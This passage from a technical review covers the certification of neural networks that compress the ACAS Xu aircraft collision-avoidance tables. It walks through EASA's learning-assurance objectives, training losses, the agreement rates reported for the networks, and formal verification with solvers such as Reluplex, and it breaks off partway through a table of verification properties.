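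Formal rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA opened for public comment on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety, so that the requirements apply to aircraft through aviation rules. The NPA proposes detailed specifications for implementing the requirements, which have no force until EASA adopts the specifications. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

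The NPA sets out a general framework, and a second proposal is supposed to connect it to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan's September report described it as still to come.

EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. It has the least force of the current documents because it is still a draft, and the guidance would not be binding even when final. The rulemaking's terms of reference name Issue 02 as its basis, so a developer in late 2026 would still work mainly from that issue.

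### The W-shaped process, applied to the table

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm descends from the requirements to the detailed design, and the right arm climbs from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA's guidance turns the V into a W by adding a learning cycle in the middle, in which developers prepare data, train a model and verify it, then build the version that will run on the aircraft and verify that too.

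The process starts with requirements, which for a learned component include its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it has to work. EASA also asks for an operational domain for the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA gives no further guidance on how to define either domain, and proposes a tabular format. Its domain for collision avoidance includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. A simpler approach is to give a permitted range for each input to the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this and considers the two approaches equivalent for its purposes. That seems right for comparing a network with the reference table, which has no entry for weather. Reaction time still has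 to be included at system level, because a correct advisory can fail if the pilot acts on it too late.

The ranges need attention because research networks often cover less than the standards do. Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, use HCAS, a simplified open-source version of the horizontal tables. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots) and covers distances only up to 56,000 feet. The standards allow speeds up to 600 knots and require surveillance of head-on intruders out to about 85,000 feet. Evidence about an HCAS network therefore does not cover an intruder at 400 knots.

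The next step is data management. Developers normally assemble separate data sets for training the model, choosing between candidate models and running the final test. They must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, then check that each set complies. This can be the hardest part of the project for a vision system, but it is almost trivial for a network that copies the reference table, because a missing state or wrong label is easy to spot. Rare encounters are also well covered, since the table has as many entries for them as for common ones. This even coverage conflicts with EASA's representativeness requirement, which says the data must reflect operating conditions, because some states occur far more often than others in real encounters.

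The usual reason for separating training and test data also doesn't apply. Developers keep test data apart so that a model cannot pass by memorising the answers, but a network that replaces a lookup table is meant to memorise them. Christensen and colleagues use the entire table for training, validation and testing, and describe the task as compressing a known function. An applicant would have to explain this departure to the authority. The explanation holds only for inputs on the grid, because the network has not been trained on the states between grid points.

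Before training, developers choose the type of network, the measure of error and the performance the network must reach. They must also decide whether to claim credit for the training software. If they claim credit, objective LM-03 requires them to qualify the software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely on that software as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished network, which no longer changes.

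After training, developers evaluate the network, study its failures and pass them on to the safety assessors. For ACAS Xu, they would list the states in which the network and the table choose different advisories, and the assessors could sort the list by consequence. Advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one while the intruder is still far away is less serious than advising "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are seconds apart.

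The developers then convert the trained network into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. They may round the weights to shorter numbers, and the flight processor may add numbers in a different order from the training computer. Both slightly change the scores the network gives to each advisory. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, this can reverse their order, so developers must show that the conversion has not damaged the network's behaviour. If they later change the processor, they must do another analysis, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

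Verification of the inference model repeats the accuracy checks and adds those that apply to any flight software, such as execution time and memory use. Integration then combines the model with its surrounding components. In ACAS Xu, these include the step that averages costs over several possible states, and a check on the network alone can miss an error there. For example, suppose state A has a weight of 60% and state B has a weight of 40%, and only two advisories are available.

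| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, state A | 10 | 12 | clear of conflict |
| Table, state B | 20 | 15 | weak left |
| Table, weighted average | 14.0 | 13.2 | weak left |
| Network, state A | 9 | 12 | clear of conflict |
| Network, state B | 18 | 15 | weak left |
| Network, weighted average | 12.6 | 13.2 | clear of conflict |

The network picks the same advisory as the table in both states, so its agreement rate is 100%. But the unit shows the pilot no conflict when the table would have produced a turn advisory. A requirement that covers only the advisory in each state is therefore too weak for this system. The requirements must also limit the errors in the costs or cover the averaged result.

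In the last check of the learning cycle, independent reviewers confirm that the developers used the right data throughout and that the data match the requirements. The conventional process follows, with tests of the whole system against its original requirements.

### The objectives that matter most for a compressed table

Issue 02 labels its objectives by phase, using the prefix LM for learning management and IMP for implementation. Several come in pairs, one for the trained network and one for the inference model, because a property that holds on the training computer might not hold after the network is converted.

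LM-04 requires the applicant to provide and justify quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the network may perform on unseen inputs than on the data used to train or test it. LM-14 requires the applicant to check these bounds against the test data.

LM-10 requires verifying the trained network against its requirements, and IMP-11 requires the same for the inference model. When a network replaces a lookup table, the table already serves as the specification, so the difficulty is showing that the network matches it in every state.

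LM-12 concerns stability, which means that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. Formally, for chosen tolerances δ and ε, any two inputs x and x′ should satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| < ε whenever |x − x′| < δ

where f is the function that the network computes. The reference table itself breaks this rule at the edge of each cell, and even a network's advisory has to switch from left to right somewhere. The developer therefore cannot promise that the advisory never changes after a small movement. A more reasonable requirement would limit the change in the costs, or keep the advisory constant except within a stated distance of the boundaries in the table.

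LM-13 concerns robustness, which means acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions. For ACAS Xu, these conditions include noisy measurements and inputs at or beyond the limits of the design domain. IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness objectives for the inference model.

Proposed Issue 03 renumbers all of these. Each new label has letters for the technology and then the phase, followed by a number. The technology letters appear to be S for supervised learning, U for unsupervised learning, R for reinforcement learning and K for knowledge-based AI. Christensen and colleagues matched the old labels to the new ones in the table, and these matches could change when EASA completes the document.

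| Issue 02 | What the applicant must provide | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | a numerical generalisation bound | S-LM-06 in advance, SU-LM-14 afterwards |
| LM-09 | the trained network's performance on test data | SU-LM-10 |
| LM-10 | verification of the trained network against requirements | SU-LM-11 |
| LM-12 | evidence that the trained network is stable | SU-LM-12 |
| LM-13 | evidence that the trained network is robust | SU-LM-13 |
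| LM-14 | a check of the generalisation bound | SU-LM-14 |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | the same stability and robustness evidence for the inference model | SU-IMP-07 |
| IMP-11 | verification of the inference model against requirements | SU-IMP-06, SU-IMP-07 |
| LM-16, IMP-12 | confirmation that verification is complete | SUR-DA-14, SURK-DA-15 |

The main substantive change splits LM-04 into two parts. Before testing, an applicant would have to predict how well the network will generalise. The applicant would then have to verify that prediction on the finished network. The prediction is harder than the verification because it has to come from theory.

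### Why random tests are not enough

An obvious way to satisfy LM-04 is to test the network on a large random sample. If the network fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, the developer needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure probability of one in a billion, this means about 3 billion tests without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 billion. Regulators of large airliners associate one in a billion per flight hour with catastrophic failures and one in ten million with hazardous ones. The rate for hazardous failures would still require 30 million tests, if each test represented an hour of flight.

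Making 3 billion test decisions independent and representative is much harder than computing them. Christensen and colleagues measured about 20 microseconds per decision for their HCAS system on a workstation's processor, so the computation would take about 17 hours. But successive seconds of one encounter are nearly the same test repeated. Each kind of encounter would also have to occur as often in the sample as in real traffic. Since nobody has recordings of 3 billion encounters, the developer would have to generate them from a statistical model of air traffic, and any error in that model would carry over into the result.

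The networks would also fail the test. Christensen and colleagues' networks match the HCAS table in 99.65% of states on average, so a random sample of 1,000 states should contain three or four disagreements. Many of these would be harmless, but the developer would have to show that and could no longer use a formula that assumes no failures.

### Why theoretical bounds are too loose

Statistical learning theory offers bounds that depend on how many different functions a network could have learned. A network that can represent very many functions can fit its training data by luck, so good results in training say less about how it will perform elsewhere. One of the simplest bounds states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

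true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where H is the number of functions the network can represent and n is the number of independent training examples.

One of the small ACAS Xu networks has 13,305 parameters of 32 bits each, or 425,760 bits, so it can represent at most 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ functions, and ln H is at most about 295,000. Its developers might train it on the roughly 9 million states in the standard's tables for one previous advisory and one value of τ. If they treat these states as independent examples, they can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 12.8 percentage points above the training error. Even if the network made no errors in training, a sharper version of the bound would still allow an error rate of 3.3% outside the training data. Both bounds are too loose to be useful for a system that must almost never fail.

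The same formula gives a looser bound for larger networks. For a vision network with 10 million parameters and a million training images, it allows an error more than 1,000 percentage points above the training error. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound provides no useful information. More refined bounds exist, but Christensen and colleagues report that EASA acknowledges, in its notes on LM-04, that these are typically too loose for large networks. They expect the same difficulty with the new objective S-LM-06.

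These bounds are loose because they must hold for any data the network might receive. A compressed table is a much easier case because a developer can run the network on every state and count the errors, which leaves no sampling uncertainty. The standard's five horizontal tables contain 448,999,200 states, less than a sixth of the 3 billion tests in the earlier calculation. Random testing would be inefficient, since 3 billion random draws from the grid would still leave about 560,000 states untested.

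EASA did not write its guidance with networks that replace finite tables in mind. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system because there are too many possible inputs, so it aims to keep the uncertainty within limits. With a finite table, developers can remove much of that uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every state and storing a correction for each error satisfies LM-04.

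The check covers every input if the unit rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network. The designs that Julian and colleagues proposed skip the rounding, so the developer still needs an argument about the inputs between grid points. A mathematical proof over each grid cell is a better candidate for that argument than a statistical bound.

### What the MLEAP project added

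EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for meeting the learning-assurance objectives. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded the project, and a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the announcement of the final report, lists three subjects: whether data represent the design domain, how to guarantee generalisation, and how to guarantee that models and learning algorithms are robust. The consortium assessed methods and tools on several aviation use cases and proposed a development pipeline that follows the W-shaped process.

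Christensen and colleagues report that, for its ACAS Xu use case, the consortium defined both the operational domain and the design domain by the network's inputs. The DLR group made the same choice because developers can take the input ranges directly from the ACAS standards. This approach also makes the domain easy to enforce, since checking whether an input is inside it takes only a few comparisons.

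A list of ranges, however, includes combinations of values that real aircraft would rarely or never produce, and it does not show how often the others occur. It therefore supports a claim about every state in the domain better than a claim about failures per flight hour. A claim about every state is achievable for a compressed table, which may be why such a simple domain has served the research well.

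MLEAP did not settle the question of generalisation bounds for large networks. EASA used the project's early findings in Issue 02, which still contains the warning that such bounds are too loose. The final report also feeds into NPA 2025-07's rulemaking task and the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft on 2 October 2026 according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

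### How the AI level and the criticality change the requirements

How strictly EASA applies each objective to a system depends on the system's AI level, which reflects how much of the decision the human hands over, and its design assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. A system can have a low AI level and still be highly critical.

EASA (2026) described the AI levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 0, the system processes information without dealing directly with a user or being linked to a decision. At Level 1, it supports a human who makes the decisions, and at Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with limited or no human intervention. Levels 1 to 3 each have two subdivisions, such as Level 1A for systems that improve what a person perceives and Level 1B for systems that help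 the person choose what to do.

A collision-avoidance unit that gives advisories to a pilot would most naturally be Level 1B. In the concept of operations that Christensen and colleagues use, the pilot first judges whether the advisory is safe to follow. This check is weaker than one might expect from the label, since the pilot may have only seconds to make it and may be unable to see the intruder.

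On an uncrewed aircraft, the unit might carry out the turn itself. The system is Level 2 if a remote pilot watches it and can override it at any moment, Level 3A if the remote pilot steps in only after an alert, and Level 3B if no human is involved. Issue 02 stops at Level 2, and NPA 2025-07 covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so a developer of a fully automatic neural ACAS Xu would have only the draft Issue 03 to work from.

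Criticality is the more immediate obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will at first accept only applications with no Level A or B items in their learned components. EASA also requires these applications to use supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service. The ACAS Xu networks meet the training requirement, since they learn from the table on the ground and do not change in flight. They would probably fail the criticality requirement, because EASA is unlikely to assign the function a level below B. In that case, EASA would initially reject a neural replacement even if its developers had verified every state in the table. EASA intends to revisit the restriction as methods improve.

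According to mefby, EASA's proposed Issue 03 would lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. If a neural ACAS Xu qualified, its required level would drop from Level B to Level C.

It is debatable whether a network that only compresses the table would qualify. The safety gains of ACAS X come from the table, and a network that copies it perfectly gives the same advisories. An applicant could reply that many aircraft cannot carry the full table, so the fair comparison is with the older system they would otherwise use. That reply holds only if there is no other way to make the table fit. If a developer can compress it without loss by conventional means, the aircraft gets the same protection without a learned component,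 and the applicant can no longer credit the benefit to the network.

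## Training a network on the table and measuring how often they agree

Any claim that a neural ACAS Xu is as safe as the reference table depends on how closely the network copies the table. Julian and colleagues trained the first such network in 2016 and revised it in 2018, and most later work starts from their networks.

They trained the network on the table itself, which lists five costs for each of 120 million states. They first rescaled every input and every cost to have a mean of zero and a range of one. Distances run to tens of thousands of feet, while angles stay between −3.14 and 3.14 radians, so without rescaling the distances would dominate the network's sums.

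The 2016 version was a single network with seven inputs, one for each state variable, and five outputs, one for each advisory. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which started at random values. At each training step, the software compared the network's costs with the table's for 65,536 states and adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce the error. One pass through the table took about 1,830 steps, and the researchers ran 1,200 passes over four days on a machine with four graphics processors.

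### A loss that protects the choice of advisory

The loss is the formula that measures the network's error during training. When trained with squared error, the usual loss for copying numbers, the network reproduced the table's costs well but not its advisories. In many states the two lowest costs are so close that a small error can reverse their order. The network matched the table's advisory in only 72 to 74% of the states where that advisory is a turn.

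One alternative is to train the network only to name the winning advisory, as Christensen and colleagues do for HCAS. That discards the costs, which ACAS Xu needs for averaging over possible states. Julian and colleagues wanted both, so they made squared error asymmetric. Let a* be the table's best advisory in a state, and let e(a) be the network's cost for advisory a minus the table's cost. The loss for that state is then

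L = Σ w(a) × e(a)²

where the sum runs over the five advisories and the weights are

- w(a) = 4k if a is the best advisory and the network's cost is too high;
- w(a) = k if a is any other advisory and the network's cost is too low;
- w(a) = 1 otherwise.

The factor k is greater than 1, so errors that could change the advisory are weighted more heavily than other errors. The extra factor of 4 balances the four other advisories against the best one. The researchers give this ratio but no value for k. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary squared error.

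The following invented state shows the difference, with k = 5. Both networks copy three of the costs exactly and get the other two slightly wrong.

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | weak left | | |
| Network A | 9.4 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | clear of conflict | 0.72 | 9.00 |
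| Network B | 10.8 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | weak left | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Network A has the smaller squared error but gives the wrong advisory. Its cost for weak left is 0.6 too high, which adds 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 to the asymmetric loss, and its cost for clear of conflict is 0.6 too low, which adds 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. Network B's errors are larger, but they widen the gap between the two advisories' costs, so the loss gives them no extra weight. Training with the asymmetric loss therefore moves the parameters towards those of B.

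With this loss, the 2016 network matched 90 to 94% of the table's turning advisories. A later paper on vertical advisories, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), adds to the loss a term proportional to the size of the harmful errors. Squared error barely corrects small errors because the slope of e² shrinks to zero with the error, yet small errors are enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal costs. The added term has a constant slope, so it keeps correcting harmful errors even when they are small.

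The asymmetric loss helps preserve only the table's best advisory, not the order of the rest. Julian and colleagues found that the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, its top two in 23.83%, and its full ranking of the five advisories in 37.94%. A network that matches the table's best advisory in 98% of states could therefore do noticeably worse than the table when the unit averages over possible states or merges results for several intruders.

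### Forty-five small networks

The single network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, or 0.6 milliseconds per state on a modern computer. The collision-avoidance unit runs on much older hardware and has one second to process every intruder. There may be 30 of them, each with several possible states. In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues first tried to speed up the network by deleting its weakest connections, but removing 60% of them doubled the error rate and still saved too little time.

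They then divided the table by previous advisory and τ, and trained one of the 45 small networks on each part. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues list the nine values of τ as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Because only one network runs for each state, the array was about 3% faster than the table. Each network took about two hours to train, and a new set of 45 took a day. The 2018 paper describes networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, while the networks other researchers have since studied have layers of 50.

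Boniol and colleagues, who compressed the standard's tables by a different method, question whether it makes sense to split the networks along τ, since they found that it influences the advisory less than the other variables do.

### What the simulations found

Julian and colleagues also tested the table and the networks in simulated encounters with sensor noise. They counted near mid-air collisions, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also counted encounters with any alert and encounters where the unit reversed the direction of a turn. The later simulations also counted split alerts, in which the unit declares the encounter clear of conflict and then alerts again.

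| Version | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2016, 1.5 million encounters* | | | | |
| Table | 154.6 | 55.5% | 0.74% | |
| Single network | 127.2 | 53.1% | 0.69% | |
| *2018, 10 million encounters* | | | | |
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| 45 networks, penalty removed from training | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
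| 45 networks, in-flight adjustments included | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The table and the encounters both changed between the two studies, so only rows from the same year are comparable.

The single network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it copied. According to the researchers, this is because the table jumps from one grid point to the next, while the network varies smoothly and sometimes alerts earlier. In one 2018 example, it alerted seven seconds earlier and avoided a near mid-air collision. The researchers warned in 2016 that their encounters concentrated on near misses, so the drop in alerts might not hold in a broader sample of traffic.

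The first set of 45 networks led to 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. It also gave fewer alerts, which would be an improvement only if the missing alerts had been unnecessary. The researchers traced part of the problem to a penalty in the table. If the unit has already ordered a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, the table penalizes clear of conflict so that the alert does not end too early. At the edge of that region, the table's value for clear of conflict drops abruptly from 15 or more to about zero, and a small continuous network reproduces such a sudden drop poorly.

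The solution was to subtract the penalty before training and add it back in flight with a short calculation. If p is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and v is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(p · v) / |v|², when the distance is |p + tv|. The unit adds the penalty if that distance is under 4,000 feet. This also helps with certification, because the rule becomes ordinary code that a reviewer can trace to a requirement.

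The other problem came from the asymmetric loss. In flight, ACAS Xu adjusts the table's costs before choosing an advisory, for example by raising the costs of the clear-of-conflict and weak-turn advisories after a strong turn. The loss widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so these adjustments changed the network's choice less often than the table's. The researchers therefore recalculated each state's best advisory with the adjustments included and used it as a* in the loss.

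The final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table and 16% more encounters with a reversal. If every encounter counted equally, the networks would have had 1,451 near mid-air collisions and the table 1,472, a difference that could easily be chance. The networks appear to have performed about as well as the table on these encounters. But random encounters can miss rare failures, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) later showed that these early networks can be unsafe over a whole encounter.

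### Why reported sizes differ

Published sizes for the compressed table range from a few megabytes to 150 MB, and 150 MB exceeds the 120 MB target for existing avionics. Most of the low figures describe the same networks, which take 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter. Saving about the same number of parameters as text takes 5 MB, the figure Manzanas Lopez and colleagues quote. Boniol and colleagues give 0.5 MB, but that covers only the nine networks that replace one of the five tables.

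The 150 MB figure comes from *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), which gives it for the same 45 networks. That would be 250 bytes per parameter, far more than any ordinary number format uses, so it cannot be the size of the weights alone. Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks that the Damour group trained itself, although the smaller set, like the 45 networks, has 50 units per layer. The group may have included program files or working memory, or confused its units. Pagetti (2023), a member of the group, later described the reduction as 4 GB to 3 MB, which is consistent with the number of parameters.

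Some totals are also larger because they include a stored extract of the table for states where the network is wrong. Boniol and colleagues estimate at least 65 MB per table with this extract included.

### Training and testing on the same states

Because the aim is to copy a known table, developers have little reason to hold back separate test data. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation", in which the network copies a table whose true values are available. Holding back a fifth of the states would leave 24 million of them out of training and give an estimate of the errors instead of an exact count. The Damour group, like Christensen and colleagues, trained and tested on every state and treated overfitting, normally a fault, as desirable.

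A network could in principle match the table at every grid point and still differ greatly from it between points. The likelihood of this depends partly on how many parameters the network has relative to the number of values it must fit. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports 2,662,704 table states for one of the 45 networks, which gives 13.3 million costs for about 13,300 parameters. With a thousand costs per parameter, the network cannot store each cost separately and has to rely on regularities in the table. An HCAS network with three hidden layers of 100 units has about 21,000 parameters for only 53,792 states. It can fit individual points much more easily, so there is more reason to doubt its behaviour between them.

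Developers can also test the network between grid points, using inputs that were not in its training data. Under the nearest-point rule, the table defines an advisory for every input, so it already supplies the correct answers for a test set of random off-grid inputs. Such a test checks only a sample of these inputs, but it would expose a network that had learned only the grid points.

Many researchers cannot make any of these comparisons because they do not have the table. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) had no access to the original training data, so it compared its repaired networks with the original networks. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes the original networks already made.

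### How an average hides the manoeuvres

Boniol and colleagues did have the standard's tables. In 2026 they tested five of the 45 published networks, one for each previous advisory. They separated the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it orders a manoeuvre.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives clear of conflict | Agreement where the table orders a manoeuvre |
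|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single agreement rate would hide most of this gap. If a share p of the states calls for a manoeuvre, the overall rate is

overall agreement = (1 − p) × agreement on clear of conflict + p × agreement on manoeuvres

The value of p depends heavily on distance. Damour and colleagues found that the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" in about 95% of states beyond 10,000 feet but only 15% of states within 5,000 feet. Suppose network 1 had the same two agreement rates at every distance. Its overall rate would be 0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44 = 95.7% beyond 10,000 feet and 0.15 × 97.76 + 0.85 × 57.44 = 63.5% within 5,000 feet. A table with many distant states would therefore produce an overall rate close to 95.7%. Even a program that always answered "clear of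 conflict", and so never advised a maneuver, would agree with the table in about 95% of states beyond 10,000 feet.

Poor training may not fully explain why the rates for manoeuvres are so much lower than the 90 to 94% that Julian and colleagues measured in 2016. That figure is for the single large network, tested on the table it was trained on. The published networks were trained on an early table with nine values of τ, whereas Boniol and colleagues compared them with the standard's tables, which have ten values of τ and many more states. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from changes to the table. If the published networks were also trained with the in-flight adjustments, they would differ from the unadjusted table by design. Boniol and colleagues do not state whether they tested each network only at the value of τ it was trained for.

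Their results are still a serious warning, because a manufacturer would have to match the table in the standard, not the one the networks learned from. An agreement rate applies only to one network and one version of the table, so a developer would have to measure it again whenever either changed.

### What to measure instead

A more useful report would give the agreement rate for each advisory within each distance band and show which advisory the network gave when it was wrong. The Damour group measured agreement separately at shorter distances and found that it fell as the intruder came closer.

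The table also makes it possible to put a price on each mistake. If the network chooses advisory b where the table's best is a*, the extra cost is

C(s, b) − C(s, a*)

using the table's costs for both. In the invented state above, choosing clear of conflict instead of weak left costs an extra 10.0 − 9.0 = 1.0, while choosing strong right costs an extra 7.0. Two networks could each disagree with the table in 1% of states, one almost always by a trivial amount and the other sometimes by a very large one. The agreement rate would be the same for both. A developer should report the largest extra costs and where they occur, because an average would hide them again.

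Each of these figures assumes that the unit makes a single mistake and then returns to the best advisory. But a network is likely to repeat its mistake a second later, when the state is similar. In the designers' model, the full expected penalty for using the network instead of the table is the expected sum of the extra costs over the encounter that the network itself produces. An extra cost of 0.5 per second for 20 seconds adds up to 10, which is worse than a single mistake with an extra cost of 7.0.

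Turns in the wrong direction should be counted separately. In a symmetrical head-on encounter, the table may assign nearly equal costs to left and right turns, and either may be safe if the aircraft keeps to it. But if the network switches sides as the encounter develops, the aircraft loses the separation it has just gained. The extra cost at any one moment may be small, so a report based on cost alone could miss the problem. Reversals increased in the 2018 simulations, which suggests that this is a practical concern for these networks.

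Many disagreements are probably harmless. *DeepSafe* searched one network for small input changes that would alter its advisory, and ACAS Xu experts judged the cases it found unimportant because they were short-range or borderline. Near a boundary between two advisories, the costs are almost equal and either choice is reasonable. Short range is a weaker reason to dismiss a disagreement. Costs can also be almost equal when the intruder is so close that no advisory is likely to help, and the mistake that matters may then have come several seconds earlier, when a turn would still have worked.

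## Proving properties of the network and of the table it copies

An agreement rate covers only the states that someone has tested, but unless the unit rounds its measurements to the grid, the network also has to handle every input in between. Suppose testers try a scaled distance x at 0 and at 0.1. Three ReLU units are enough to hide a spike between those points:

s(x) = max(0, x − 0.04) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.05) + max(0, x − 0.06)

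This function is zero outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06, including at both test points, but it rises to 0.01 at x = 0.05. With an output weight of 1,000, it would add 10 to a cost there, which could easily change the advisory. Training is unlikely to produce such a neat spike, but the two tests cannot rule one out. Testing every input is impossible because five 32-bit inputs allow 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations. Testing points would be enough if the developer also knew the maximum rate at which the costs can change between them, but that maximum must hold across a whole region, so it needs a proof.

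Programs called solvers look for such proofs by searching a region of inputs for one that makes the network produce a forbidden result. If a solver finds one, the property fails and the input is a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region. These properties are open-loop, meaning they concern one decision at a time and not the flight path that follows.

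### How Reluplex searches

Only the ReLU units in a ReLU network are nonlinear, and each is either active, passing its sum on, or inactive, giving zero. Once a solver has chosen active or inactive for every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can then check whether any input meets all the conditions.

The number of combinations of cases doubles with each unit and reaches 2³⁰⁰ for one of the small ACAS Xu networks, too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Their solver, also called Reluplex, tries to avoid most of the combinations by splitting into cases as late as possible. Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the networks it tests.

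Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out. At first, these values may violate the ReLU function. For example, a unit might have −0.3 going in and 0.5 coming out, when a ReLU would output 0. Reluplex then repairs the pair by changing one of the values, which may violate another equation and require further repairs. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after five repairs to the same unit.

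Throughout the search, Reluplex also tightens the upper and lower limits on each variable. If the lower limit on a unit's sum is positive, the unit is active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the rest needed no split. If the limits contradict each other, the solver can abandon the current case and sometimes undo several earlier splits.

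Reluplex was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. It answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best of the other solvers answered three. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong.

### Proving a property with bounds

A faster approach is to calculate limits on the values in each layer in turn, then check whether the output limits are tight enough to prove the property. The limits are approximate but always contain the true values, so any property the method proves is true, although it can fail to prove some true properties.

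Consider a toy network with one input x, the scaled angle to the intruder, which runs from −1 to 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x),

and its output is the cost of clear of conflict minus the cost of weak left:

d = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The developer wants to prove that d is always positive, so that clear of conflict never has the lowest cost.

The simplest method treats each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so d lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. This range does not rule out a negative d. Its lower limit is too low because the two units can never both equal 1.

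Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1, so d is at least 0.5. For x from 0 to 1, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so d is again at least 0.5.

Newer solvers can often avoid the split by using sloping lines as limits instead of fixed numbers. On the range from −1 to 1, the line (x + 1)/2 is never below h₁, and the line (1 − x)/2 is never below h₂. Adding them gives

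h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

so d is at least 0.5, with no split at all. The lines work because they preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x.

In a network with six hidden layers, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up. Solvers therefore calculate bounds for the whole region first. If those bounds don't prove the property, the solvers split the region or a unit in two and try again on each part.

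### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. The times below are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| | Situation | Required result | Networks checked | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | cost of clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, unfinished on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23.0 |
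| 3 | intruder close ahead and approaching | not clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 |
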